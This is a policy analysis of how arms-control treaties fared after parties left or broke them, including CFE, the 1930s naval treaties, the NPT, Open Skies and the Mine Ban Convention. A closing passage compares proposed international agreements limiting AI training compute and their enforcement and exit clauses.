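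In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan went to war and in six weeks recovered much of the territory it had lost. In September 2023 a short offensive gave it the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh, and nearly all the Armenians who lived there fled. Armenia and Azerbaijan were both bound by the treaty throughout, and the other parties were still observing it among themselves. The limits did not hold between these two countries, where they mattered most. Better compliance might not have prevented either war, since both depended on drones, training, and Turkish and Russian policy as well as on tank numbers.

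Armenia then grew more secretive. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) reports that Armenia has sent no yearly data under the separate Vienna Document since December 2019, citing the conflict. Azerbaijan, which won the conflict, met all its Vienna Document commitments in 2024.

### After the suspensions of 2023

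Once the NATO members had suspended the treaty, any that had been limiting their forces to comply with it were free to expand them. Poland and Germany are the obvious countries to watch, because both are rearming and have neighbors that would notice a buildup.

Poland had 900 tanks in 2011, and the treaty allowed it 1,730. It has since given many of its older tanks to Ukraine and ordered several hundred American and South Korean ones. It placed the first of those orders in 2022, when it was still obliged to the other parties to stay within its ceilings, so it was evidently not waiting for the treaty to end. It could replace every tank it had in 2011 and add another 800 before reaching the old limit.

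Poland may exceed its ceiling for artillery before its ceilings for other weapons. In 2011 it had 1,048 pieces against a limit of 1,610, which covers rocket launchers and heavy mortars as well as guns. Since 2022 it has signed agreements for hundreds of howitzers from South Korea and hundreds of rocket launchers from South Korea and the United States. If it takes delivery of all of them and keeps its older guns, it could well exceed 1,610. That would be the first clear case of a NATO member exceeding a ceiling it used to observe, and it would suggest that the treaty, had it survived, would have begun to constrain Poland.

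Germany has said it will voluntarily keep to its old ceilings. This promise does little to restrict its tank force. Germany had 1,048 tanks in 2011 against a ceiling of 4,069, so it could double that number and still use only about half its allowance. The margin is narrower for armoured combat vehicles, at 2,050 against 3,281, so a large German purchase of infantry carriers would test the promise more.

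Ukraine has the strongest reason to exceed its ceilings, but they were generous. In 2017, three years into the fighting in the east, it had 1,818 tanks, 2,985 armoured combat vehicles and 2,800 artillery pieces. It could have added nearly 1,400 tanks, 2,000 armoured vehicles and 800 guns while staying within its 2011 limits. Since the full-scale invasion, it has received a great deal of Western equipment and lost much in battle, and its current totals are a wartime secret.

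No party appears to have announced that it has passed a ceiling it kept before November 2023, but this is weak evidence that the parties limited their forces, since they no longer have to announce it. Checking has also become harder. The State Department notes that Poland still had a pandemic-era pause on Vienna Document visits at the end of 2024, though it allowed some activities, and that no state tried to inspect there that year. Three years is also a short time to judge by, because armies often wait longer than that between ordering tanks and receiving the last of them.

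### What the treaty may have done anyway

Defenders of the treaty can accept nearly all of this and still say that it was useful. Their best argument is that states plan for what their neighbours might do, as well as for what they have. A government that knows its neighbour's tanks are legally capped, and that it would see any build-up in the yearly figures, has less reason to buy more tanks as a precaution. On this view, low holdings are partly a result of the treaty, so holdings below the ceilings do not show that it was useless.

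This argument has some merit, particularly for the 1990s, when the destruction of tens of thousands of weapons under inspection made later cuts safer for everyone. It is less convincing for the years after 2007. A ceiling of 4,069 German tanks can't have reassured anyone very much, because even 3,000 would have alarmed Germany's neighbours. The state that most of them worried about was Russia, which was outside the system by then.

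The yearly data were more useful than the ceilings. Every recipient could see 52 more American tanks in Europe in one year, or 205 more Ukrainian guns in another, and could ask why. Azerbaijan reported its excess, so its neighbours, including Armenia, knew how large it was, though knowing this did not enable them to stop it.

Inspections and regular reporting also produced a few small corrections. In January 2008 Ukraine was 33 artillery pieces over a limit for active units. It cut the excess to nine a year later and to one by 2010. Armenia reported in May 2019 that it had scrapped 21 armoured combat vehicles above its limit. These are the clearest cases of a remaining party changing its forces to fit the treaty after Russia stopped carrying it out, and they involve a few dozen weapons. Ukraine may have made its correction by moving guns into storage, where they did not count towards that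 limit.

The treaty's limits on where forces could be stationed are more likely to have had an effect, because the flank zones were much closer to their ceilings than the continent as a whole. Greece, Norway and Turkey had 4,239 tanks in 2011, and the Western flank ceiling for active units was 4,700. American tanks sent there would have counted against the same ceiling, which might have discouraged a large permanent deployment. But there was room for at least 461 more tanks, over seven times as many as the United States had in all of Europe in early 2015. Until then, the United States showed no sign of wanting a deployment large enough to reach the limit.

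## Other arms treaties that lost a party, 1934–2026

The CFE Treaty was easy to keep in one respect, because most of the parties that kept it after 2007 never wanted as many weapons as it allowed. Other arms treaties have also lost members, and some constrained the remaining states more. Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s, North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and Russia left the Open Skies Treaty, and five European states have recently left the ban on anti-personnel mines. Most of these states gave notice and withdrew, whereas Russia stopped implementing the CFE Treaty in 2007 but remained a party. The remaining states still had to decide whether to carry on, loosen the limits or leave as well.

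### The naval treaties after Japan's notice

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battle fleets. Japan could have six tons of battleships for every ten allowed to the United States or Britain. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore of more than 16 inches. A 1930 treaty signed in London extended the limits to smaller warships.

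Japanese officers came to see the ratio as a danger. They planned to wear down the American fleet with submarines and light forces as it crossed the Pacific, then fight what remained. According to *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*, they tried this repeatedly in war games but never found the fleet quickly enough for the plan to work. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and on 15 January 1936 it walked out of a conference in London on a replacement. Both dates come from a catalogue of court exhibits listed on Cultural Japan, a portal to Japanese archives.

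Japan's notice ended the Washington treaty for all five parties at the end of 1936, because the treaty's final provisions let any one state end it for everybody. Britain and its dominions, France and the United States therefore signed a new one, the Second London Naval Treaty, on 25 March 1936. Italy stayed out at first. The new treaty limited only the characteristics of each new ship, with no ratios and no cap on fleet size, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

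| Type of ship | Largest size | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 35,000 tons | 14 inches, or 16 if a Washington party refused the lower limit |
| Aircraft carriers | 23,000 tons | 6.1 inches |
| Cruisers and destroyers, until 1943 | 8,000 tons | 6.1 inches |
| Submarines | 2,000 tons | 5.1 inches |

Each party also had to send the others its building programme in the first four months of the year. At least four months before laying a ship's keel, it had to tell them the ship's size, speed and guns, so that they would have time to plan a response.

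### How the parties could exceed the limits

The drafters knew that Japan might build whatever it liked, so they included several ways to loosen the treaty's limits. Contemporaries called these "escalator" clauses.

| Trigger | What a party could then do | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A party to the Washington treaty had not accepted 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937 | Mount 16-inch guns on battleships | None; the limit rose automatically |
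| An outsider authorised, built or acquired a battleship, carrier or submarine above the limits | Exceed the limits as far as its own security required | Notify the others with reasons, consult, and wait three months from the first notice |
| Any state's cruiser building threatened a party's security | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, with guns of up to 8 inches | Notify the others with reasons |
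| Some other change threatened a party's security | Change that year's building programme, but stay within the size limits | Notify, consult, and wait three months |
| A party went to war and needed more ships | Suspend any or all of its obligations | Notify; the others consult and may suspend too |

The clause on countries outside the treaty did the most to keep the parties in it. A party that invoked the clause had to state exactly how far it meant to depart from the limits, and the parties then had to try to keep departures to a minimum. If they agreed on a new common limit, it replaced the old one. If they did not, every party was free to depart from the limits after three months, including those that had given no notice. A party could therefore respond to Japan without leaving the treaty, and the others had three months to bargain over its response.

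### Guns in 1937

American diplomatic telegrams, later published by the State Department, show how the parties used these clauses. Early in 1937, according to a telegram from Secretary of State Cordell Hull (file *500.A15A5/851a*), Britain told Washington that the main naval powers other than Japan had accepted a 14-inch limit on guns, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Britain asked Japan not to be the only state opposed, but Japan refused on 27 March 1937, and the limit rose to 16 inches.

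This did not help Britain with its next ships. According to a 2018 article by Matthew Wright on the naval history site Navy General Board, the Admiralty did not expect Japan to accept the lower limit and had hoped to put 16-inch guns on its 1937 ships. But Japan would not announce its refusal before the deadline, and big guns took so long to make that the Admiralty had to order them by late 1936. It therefore ordered three more battleships with 14-inch guns, for a total of five. The United States, on a later schedule, gave its *North Carolina* class 16-inch guns.

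In this case a treaty limit clearly changed what a navy built, which is harder to show for any NATO army under the CFE Treaty. The limit put Britain at a disadvantage, although Britain had pressed hardest for smaller guns, mainly to save money. The automatic clause worked as written, but its deadline came after Britain had to commit to a gun size.

### Tonnage in 1938

The limit on size did not rise with the limit on guns, though Wright notes that some standard works say it did. To exceed 35,000 tons, a party had to point to an oversized ship that a country outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired. Japan was hiding its programme. Britain, the United States and France asked for its plans on 5 February 1938, and Japan declined to reveal them a week later. Japanese naval circles argued that secrecy was essential for a country with a weaker navy, according to *NAVY STRENGTH*, an April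 1938 press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

Japan's ambassador in London did ask privately what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. Johnson reported from the US embassy on 1 March (*500.A15A5 Construction/124*) that the Foreign Office had suggested a statement that Japan was building nothing above the limits and had no present intention of doing so. The statement would also give maximum tonnages and calibres and promise a warning before any change. The ambassador asked whether Japan would receive the same information in return, and the British saw no objection. They did not expect the idea to succeed, and it came to nothing.

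At the same meeting, the French representative said his government had been unable to establish that Japan was building such ships. A week later, Hull wrote in a telegram, *500.A15A5 Construction/127* (1938), that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship and that using the clause was therefore "open to serious objection". He proposed relying on Japan's silence instead. The draft reason in the U.S. State Department's *500.A15A5 Construction/133* was that Japan's refusal left the parties no choice but to accept the reports they had received.

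That stretched the clause, which required an actual ship, not just a suspicion of one. On a strict reading, though, any country outside the treaty could have prevented the clause from being used by closing its shipyards to visitors. The suspicion was also correct, because Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937.

Britain and the United States gave notice around the end of March. France said it would exceed 35,000 tons only if another European power did so first. The Americans wanted no upper limit, which alarmed Britain and France. Kennedy described a meeting on 12 April in a report to Washington (*500.A15A5 Construction/154*). The French feared that open-ended building would encourage the navies of continental Europe and spread to smaller ships. The British said that even a high limit was better than none. Britain had its own agreements with Germany and the Soviet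 Union, and would have to tell both governments what it meant to build.

Britain wanted a limit of about 40,000 tons, partly because a 45,000-ton ship built to its requirements would have been too wide for its home dockyards. Washington settled the matter in May. Hull wrote in *500.A15A5 Construction/167* that the United States would accept 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns, or else each power would keep "complete freedom".

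The three governments signed a protocol setting the limit at 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938, three months after the notices. Duff Cooper, the minister for the navy, told Parliament that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest it could get, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938). Britain would stop at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped that other European navies would too. It signed a parallel protocol with Germany the same day. Poland's official journal of laws, Dziennik Ustaw, published another for Poland, and Italy acceded in December, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

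### What the naval limits achieved and what Japan gained

The new limit was still too low to match Japan's ships. British and American officials believed Japan's battleships would be at least 43,000 tons. Navy General Board puts the *Yamato* class at more than 69,000 tons, and even the lower estimates exceed 60,000. Its guns were 18.1 inches, while the remaining parties still limited themselves to 16 inches. The United States built its *Iowa* class to the new limit, although the designers' first sketches exceeded 49,000 tons. Britain ordered two ships of about 40,500 tons but never finished them.

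The treaty had entered into force in July 1937 and held for just over two years. Britain suspended it under the war clause on 3 September 1939, the day it declared war on Germany, and France followed a week later. The United States, though neutral, also suspended it on 2 October. The reason Hull (1939) gave in *500.A15A5/965a* was simply that several other parties had done so.

Japan gained secrecy and the two largest battleships ever built, but it faced a competitor with far greater resources. The National Interest's *71,000 Tons of Total Terror* puts Japan's economy at the start of the war at less than a quarter the size of America's, and argues that the treaties had spared Japan an arms race it could not win. The United States completed ten new battleships between 1941 and 1944.

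Japan's withdrawal only partly explains that imbalance. EBSCO's *United States Begins Building a Two-Ocean Navy* (2023) dates the start of the big American expansion, the "two-ocean navy", to 14 June 1940, the day German troops entered Paris. The United States was then preparing for two enemies and would probably have built much of that fleet even if Japan had stayed in the treaty.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

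The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-armed states and obliges all its other parties not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check those other parties' civilian nuclear plants. North Korea joined in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its declarations, it gave notice of withdrawal, but it halted the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

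On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. The treaty lets a state leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the state must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice. North Korea argued that it had used up all but one day of that period in 1993, before it suspended its earlier withdrawal. Many governments doubted this, and the parties never agreed on whether it had left. At their meetings the chair put North Korea's nameplate aside so that nobody had to rule on the question.

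No other party followed. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) describes the treaty as including all but four of the world's states. India, Israel and Pakistan, all of which have nuclear weapons, never joined. Many parties did not want nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing by staying, as was true of the NATO armies that were far below their tank ceilings.

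Japan and South Korea are a better test of the treaty, because North Korean missiles can reach both and both have advanced nuclear industries. In South Korean opinion polls, a majority regularly favours the country having its own nuclear weapons. Both countries have stayed in the treaty, probably less because of its rules than because the United States has promised to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty while the United States gave it a larger voice in planning for nuclear war. The United States was in effect offering an exposed party protection in return for keeping to the treaty's limits, and most parties to most treaties have no ally able to do that.

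North Korea got the weapons it wanted. It carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. In 2024 it was still expanding its arsenal, tested many missiles and revealed a new uranium enrichment plant, according to the German government. A long series of UN sanctions cut it off from most legal trade, but these began only after its first test in October 2006, almost four years after it left the treaty. Withdrawal by itself therefore did it rather little harm. The sanctions have also weakened since Russia drew closer to North Korea. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them.

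Iranian politicians have repeatedly threatened to take their country out of the treaty, and calls to leave grew louder after the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. If Iran left, the cause would more likely be its conflict with the United States and Israel than North Korea's announced withdrawal in 2003.

### Open Skies without its two largest members

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, provides for observation flights and shared images, which made the loss of CFE data in 2011 matter less to Russia. It does not limit weapons, so a state that takes part gives up only some secrecy.

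Disputes over flights began well before any party left the treaty. Georgia stopped admitting Russian flights in 2012, and Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. The yearly allocation of flights required consensus among all 34 parties. In 2018 a dispute between Georgia and Russia prevented agreement, and almost no flights took place.

The United States cited the Russian restrictions when it gave notice in May 2020, and it left on 22 November. Russia could still photograph American bases in Europe, but the United States could no longer fly over Russia. Most of the remaining parties were American allies, however, and they could still photograph Russia and might quietly share the pictures with the United States.

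Russia therefore asked the other parties for written guarantees that they would not share images of Russia with the United States, and that they would let Russian aircraft fly over all their territory, including American bases. The allies answered that the treaty already dealt with both points, since it gave images only to parties and allowed their use only for the treaty's purposes. Russia called this inadequate, began its own withdrawal in January 2021 and left on 18 December.

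The fear of leaks was reasonable, because no one can inspect what allied intelligence services tell each other. But the guarantee Russia wanted would have repeated a promise the allies had already made and would have been no easier to check. The American exit also gave Russia a reason to end flights over its territory, which it may have wanted to do anyway. Russia's withdrawal took effect about two months before it invaded Ukraine. Poland later raised a similar worry, that Belarus would pass CFE data to Russia.

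Thirty-two states remained, most of them NATO members or friendly to NATO, with Belarus the main exception. They kept making observation flights over one another. Germany had bought an aircraft for this, and the German government's report for 2024 still has an annex on Germany's flights and on other states' flights with Germans on board. The flights keep crews and procedures in working order, but the parties learn little about the army they worry about most by photographing friendly countries.

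The United States lost little intelligence, since its satellites show more than the treaty's cameras did. It did lose a source of pictures that it could openly share with allies that had no satellites. In May 2021 the Biden administration decided not to rejoin. Russia lost its flights over Europe and the American bases there, but it also ended other states' right under the treaty to observe its forces from the air.

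### The Mine Ban Convention and a rival outside it

The convention against anti-personnel mines, which 122 states signed in Ottawa in December 1997, forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer these weapons "under any circumstances". The campaigners and governments behind it wanted a ban without exceptions, so it allows no reservations. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

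Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine, and nearby states concluded that the Ottawa Convention's ban on anti-personnel mines left them at a disadvantage. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland announced plans to withdraw two weeks later. The withdrawals took effect after the six months' notice the convention requires.

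| State | Left on |
|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 |

*The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), an article on the self-published news site Global Rift, reports that 162 parties remained as of 3 December 2026. Most are far from Russia, and their obligations have not changed. Under the convention, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 have cleared every known minefield on their territory.

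Ukraine could not leave in the same way. If a state is at war when its notice runs out, the convention delays the withdrawal until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore declared that it was suspending the convention for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the convention does not permit this.

The critics have the stronger legal case. The convention contains no suspension clause, and the other parties have not all consented. Ukraine cannot rely on a breach by Russia, which was never a party. To plead changed circumstances, Ukraine would have to explain how a promise that holds "under any circumstances" lapses in a war. Even so, this left Ukraine bound by a ban that Russia does not follow, and Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of mines gives "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Ukraine's compliance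 was already in doubt. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons* (2024) mentions allegations of limited Ukrainian mine use that were under investigation in 2023, and says such use would be a major violation if confirmed.

The five states that left can now make and lay mines, and they have faced little beyond criticism for leaving. The damage to the ban is harder to measure. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use and production. The exits cannot explain that figure, since the earliest took effect in the last days of the year.

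### Comparing the four

| | Naval limits | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Open Skies | Mine Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the state that left an essential party? | Yes | Only for its neighbours | Yes, both were | No; the state that mattered never joined |
| Who stayed? | Allies, with rivals tied in by side agreements | Allies and rivals | Mostly allies | Mostly states far from Russia |
| Did the limits cost those who stayed much? | Yes | Little for most, much for South Korea | No | Little for most, much near Russia |
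| Could members respond in steps? | Yes | No | No | No |
| What happened? | Limits rose twice and ended with the war | No one else has left | 32 parties carry on | 162 parties carry on |

The loss of an essential party did not end these treaties automatically. Open Skies survived the loss of its two largest members, and the CFE Treaty survived without Russia for sixteen years. Open Skies survived partly because it demands little of its remaining parties, but they also get little from it. Where a limit was burdensome and a dangerous state was not bound by it, governments responded in different ways. Britain and the United States raised the limit, South Korea obtained a stronger American guarantee, and Poland left the treaty.

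When a party leaves a treaty, having rivals among the remaining parties can be a reason to keep its limits. In 1938, Britain and France insisted on a ceiling partly because Germany and the Soviet Union were in the system. Allies can keep a limit easily, but they can also easily do without one. The United States, which had no comparable European rival to restrain, was the party most willing to drop the ceiling altogether.

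The naval clauses also show a drawback of responding in steps. They kept three governments talking and exchanging building plans after the old limits had become untenable. But Japan's conduct raised the limit for everyone, so suspicions about a Japanese shipyard made it lawful for Germany to build a 45,000-ton battleship, as France had feared.

Finland might have stayed in the Mine Ban Convention if, for example, the treaty had let parties lay mines along borders with states outside it. Supporters of the ban reasonably reply that its strength comes from the stigma it attaches to the weapon everywhere. An exception for threatened countries would cover most of the governments that want mines.

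Four cases chosen because they are well documented cannot establish a rule. Treaties that collapsed quickly and quietly are less likely to appear in such a sample. The effects of the conditions are also hard to separate. Only the naval treaty had a full set of steps, but it was also the only one of the four to run into a world war, so its short life is weak evidence about whether steps work. Four is also a small sample. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counts more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral agreements of all kinds since 1945.

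Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) examined the question on a larger scale in *Hello, Goodbye*, using data on 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and about 200 withdrawals. They found that two of the main factors linked to withdrawal were diverging foreign policy preferences and contagion, meaning that states were more likely to leave when others had left. Nationalism was not a key driver, though many commentators had blamed it.

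The finding applies only loosely to arms treaties. Most of the organisations in the data do not limit armed forces, so one member's exit does not expose the rest to new weapons. It is also hard to tell whether states are copying each other or reacting to the same cause. Four of the five governments that left the Mine Ban within two months had planned their exits together, and all five were reacting to Russia, but in a dataset the exits would look like contagion. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in after its neighbours left.

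## What proposed AI compute agreements say about violation and exit

Treaties on tanks and battleships relied on states being able to count each other's weapons. Most people who want international limits on AI have settled on counting compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity, so inspectors can find the sites and count the chips. The chips also come from very few suppliers. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and that only the Dutch firm ASML can build the most advanced machines needed to make them.

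Compute is harder to limit than tanks in one respect, because developers keep learning to do more with less of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, a state could stay within a fixed cap while its developers trained a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start.

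### What governments have agreed

As of early December 2026, no agreement between governments limits compute. At a summit in Washington on 25 September, the presidents of the two leading AI powers, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' summaries, which match closely except that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two states will speed up work on military crisis communications.

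*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. It is unclear whether it did. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as confirming "no specific new AI developments" from the summit, and reports that Trump meant to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work.

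The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is a binding treaty on AI, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes it as the first of its kind. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap compute.

### Four proposals

Researchers and campaigners have drafted the proposed agreements to limit AI compute. An early draft, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Most such proposals measure training in operations, or single arithmetic steps. According to a review by Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil chose a threshold of 10²¹ operations, while other proposals set thresholds as high as 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many.

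Four later proposals differ mainly in which states they rely on. In July 2024 O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies adopt common safety rules, share the benefits of AI with other members and keep advanced chips from states that refuse to join. The idea of a "conditional" AI safety treaty also appeared in 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues developed it in March 2025. It would let developers keep building powerful models unless government testers found the risk unacceptable.

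Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a full draft agreement of fifteen articles in November 2025. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The most recent of the four proposals, Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is a July 2026 paper on how a compute cap should end. It makes recommendations but has no treaty text.

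| | Chips for Peace, 2024 | Conditional treaty, 2025 | Superintelligence draft, 2025 | Finke's plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Common safety standards, no number | Audits above a threshold, with a pause if the risk is too high | No training above 10²⁴ operations | A cap on training, raised in steps |
| Expected members | The United States and its democratic allies, then most states | The United States and China at least | The United States and China, then nearly all states | NATO members and China |
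| Who finds a breach | Inspectors, other members and, informally, the strongest states | Not stated | The United States and China, by consensus | Not stated |
| Response | Expulsion and loss of chips | Not stated | Sanctions, then force as a last resort | Mainly loss of reputation |
| Notice to leave | Not stated | Not stated | 12 months | 4 months |
| Do limits continue among the rest? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

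None of the proposed agreements specifies how many states must ratify it before it takes effect. Scher and colleagues give parties 120 days after the agreement enters into force to declare their chips, but include no clause on when it enters into force.

Their limits are otherwise the most detailed of the four. They would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used for its V3 model. For training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer with only undeclared chips could not break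 the ban quickly.

The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient, because efficiency gains would otherwise make the cap ineffective. Violations would be harder to spot than a large data centre, so the draft proposes interviews with researchers, auditors in risky organisations and protection for whistleblowers.

These limits fall mostly on training new models. The draft's 2025 assessment was that existing models could not do much to advance AI by themselves. AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so a violator might gain by running models it already has. Inspectors would find that harder to detect than training.

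### Who decides that a party has broken the rules

Under the superintelligence draft, any party may complain about another. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaint can go to an Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China. The council can rule that a violation has occurred and can order an inspection of a suspected site, which the host must open within 24 hours. Both decisions require consensus.

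Every party to the CFE Treaty could block a finding against itself in the Joint Consultative Group. Under the draft, only council members could, so the council could rule against France or India despite their objections. But the United States and China could each veto any ruling about their own conduct, and their violations would matter most. Partly for this reason, the draft gives both states everything the inspectors collect and lets them run their own checks, so each could reach its own conclusion about the other. The remaining parties would not have an equal right to the evidence and might have to choose between an American and a Chinese account.

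The conditional treaty has AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI systems, judge models. An institute may get the closest access only to models built in its own country, so states would largely be assessing their own companies and accepting each other's results. The parties must ensure that a dangerous project stops, but no body is responsible for ruling that a party has failed to do so.

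O'Keefe expects a central organisation to send inspectors, and expects members to review one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The most influential members, especially the United States, would also use their intelligence services and diplomacy to find lapses. This is realistic about power, but it leaves open who would find a lapse by the United States.

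### What the others may do in response

If the council in the superintelligence draft finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII also allows any party to sabotage a state's computers, seize its chips or use military force against its data centres if there is "credible evidence" that the state is violating the limits in order to build superintelligence. Under a companion rule, unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits is presumed to have that aim, so a single oversized training run could be enough to permit these actions. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in emergencies. The acting state must publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends, and the other parties agree not to retaliate.

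General international law does not allow countermeasures that involve force. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one on any ordinary reading. The Charter also prevails over other treaties where they conflict. A party arguably accepted the risk of a strike by signing, but the draft also covers states that never joined and so never accepted that risk.

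All these steps aim to make the violator comply. None of the four proposals gives the remaining parties a right to raise their own limits in response, which the 1936 naval treaty did. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it, so a second state that exceeded the cap would add to the danger instead of balancing the first, as a second tank army can. However, their draft does not exclude the general law on breach, so a party that cared more about keeping up with the violator could try to suspend the agreement under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention.

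Finke expects less from enforcement. He assumes that states will not be able to stop a violator by withholding digital keys to its AI chips, though some researchers hope this will one day be possible. Large states would then lose little materially by cheating and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Russia was in a similar position after 2007.

### How a party leaves

Scher and colleagues would let a state withdraw if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The CFE Treaty sets the same test, but they propose a notice period of 12 months instead of 150 days. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable under supervision. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it worked towards superintelligence. They found little precedent for this in earlier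 treaties.

A state that wants to leave so it can build more powerful AI has no reason to give up its chips first. The draft's commentary acknowledges this problem and notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons program after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The clause would be weakest against the United States and China, the two states that matter most, because either would keep its council seat during its year of notice, and the council must approve where the chips go.

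The commentary also lists stronger methods that the draft leaves out. American and Chinese officials could put switches in each other's data centres that would shut them down permanently. New chips could need regular approval from several states to keep working, or states could build their data centres in third countries. Any of these would make surrender easier to enforce without bombing. But secure versions of the hardware do not exist yet, and the commentary cites an estimate that they would take two to five years to develop. A government would also have to accept that a rival could turn off its computers during an unrelated crisis.

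Finke recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. The short period is meant to let a party leave in time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement buys enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a comparable site so far took about four months.

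A short notice period helps a party that leaves because of a threat from an outsider, but it does little to protect the others when the departing party is the danger. That party could build its data centre during the four months and start training above the cap as soon as they ended. A year's notice gives the remaining parties more time, but a party that an outsider was about to overtake might break the agreement rather than wait. Different notice periods for the two situations would help, though neither proposal has them.

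If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington naval treaty. That treaty is a strange example, since Japan ended it for every party by giving notice. Finke also suggests that an outsider's progress could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, but an exit clause written for that event would weaken the argument.

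### Whether the limits continue among the rest

No proposal says whether the other parties would still have to keep the limits among themselves after one party broke them or left. Under general treaty law they would, at least on paper, until they suspended or ended the agreement.

The superintelligence draft would be hard to operate without one of its two leading states. If China left and no other state had joined the council, the United States would be the only member. Amendments need only the council's consensus, so the United States could rewrite the agreement alone for every other party, including the cap. No state could lawfully carry out a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, because each one needs approval from both a Chinese and an American inspector. The same problems would arise, with the roles switched, if the United States left.

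Finke's agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A fixed term might help the agreement survive a violation, because the remaining parties would be committed for a few years at most. It would also let a dissatisfied party leave easily by refusing to extend.

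Scholefield and colleagues write that their conditional treaty needs the United States and China to be effective, but they include no clause for what happens if either country stops complying. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace provides for expulsion, which implies that the agreement would continue among the remaining members.

### Two powers or a club

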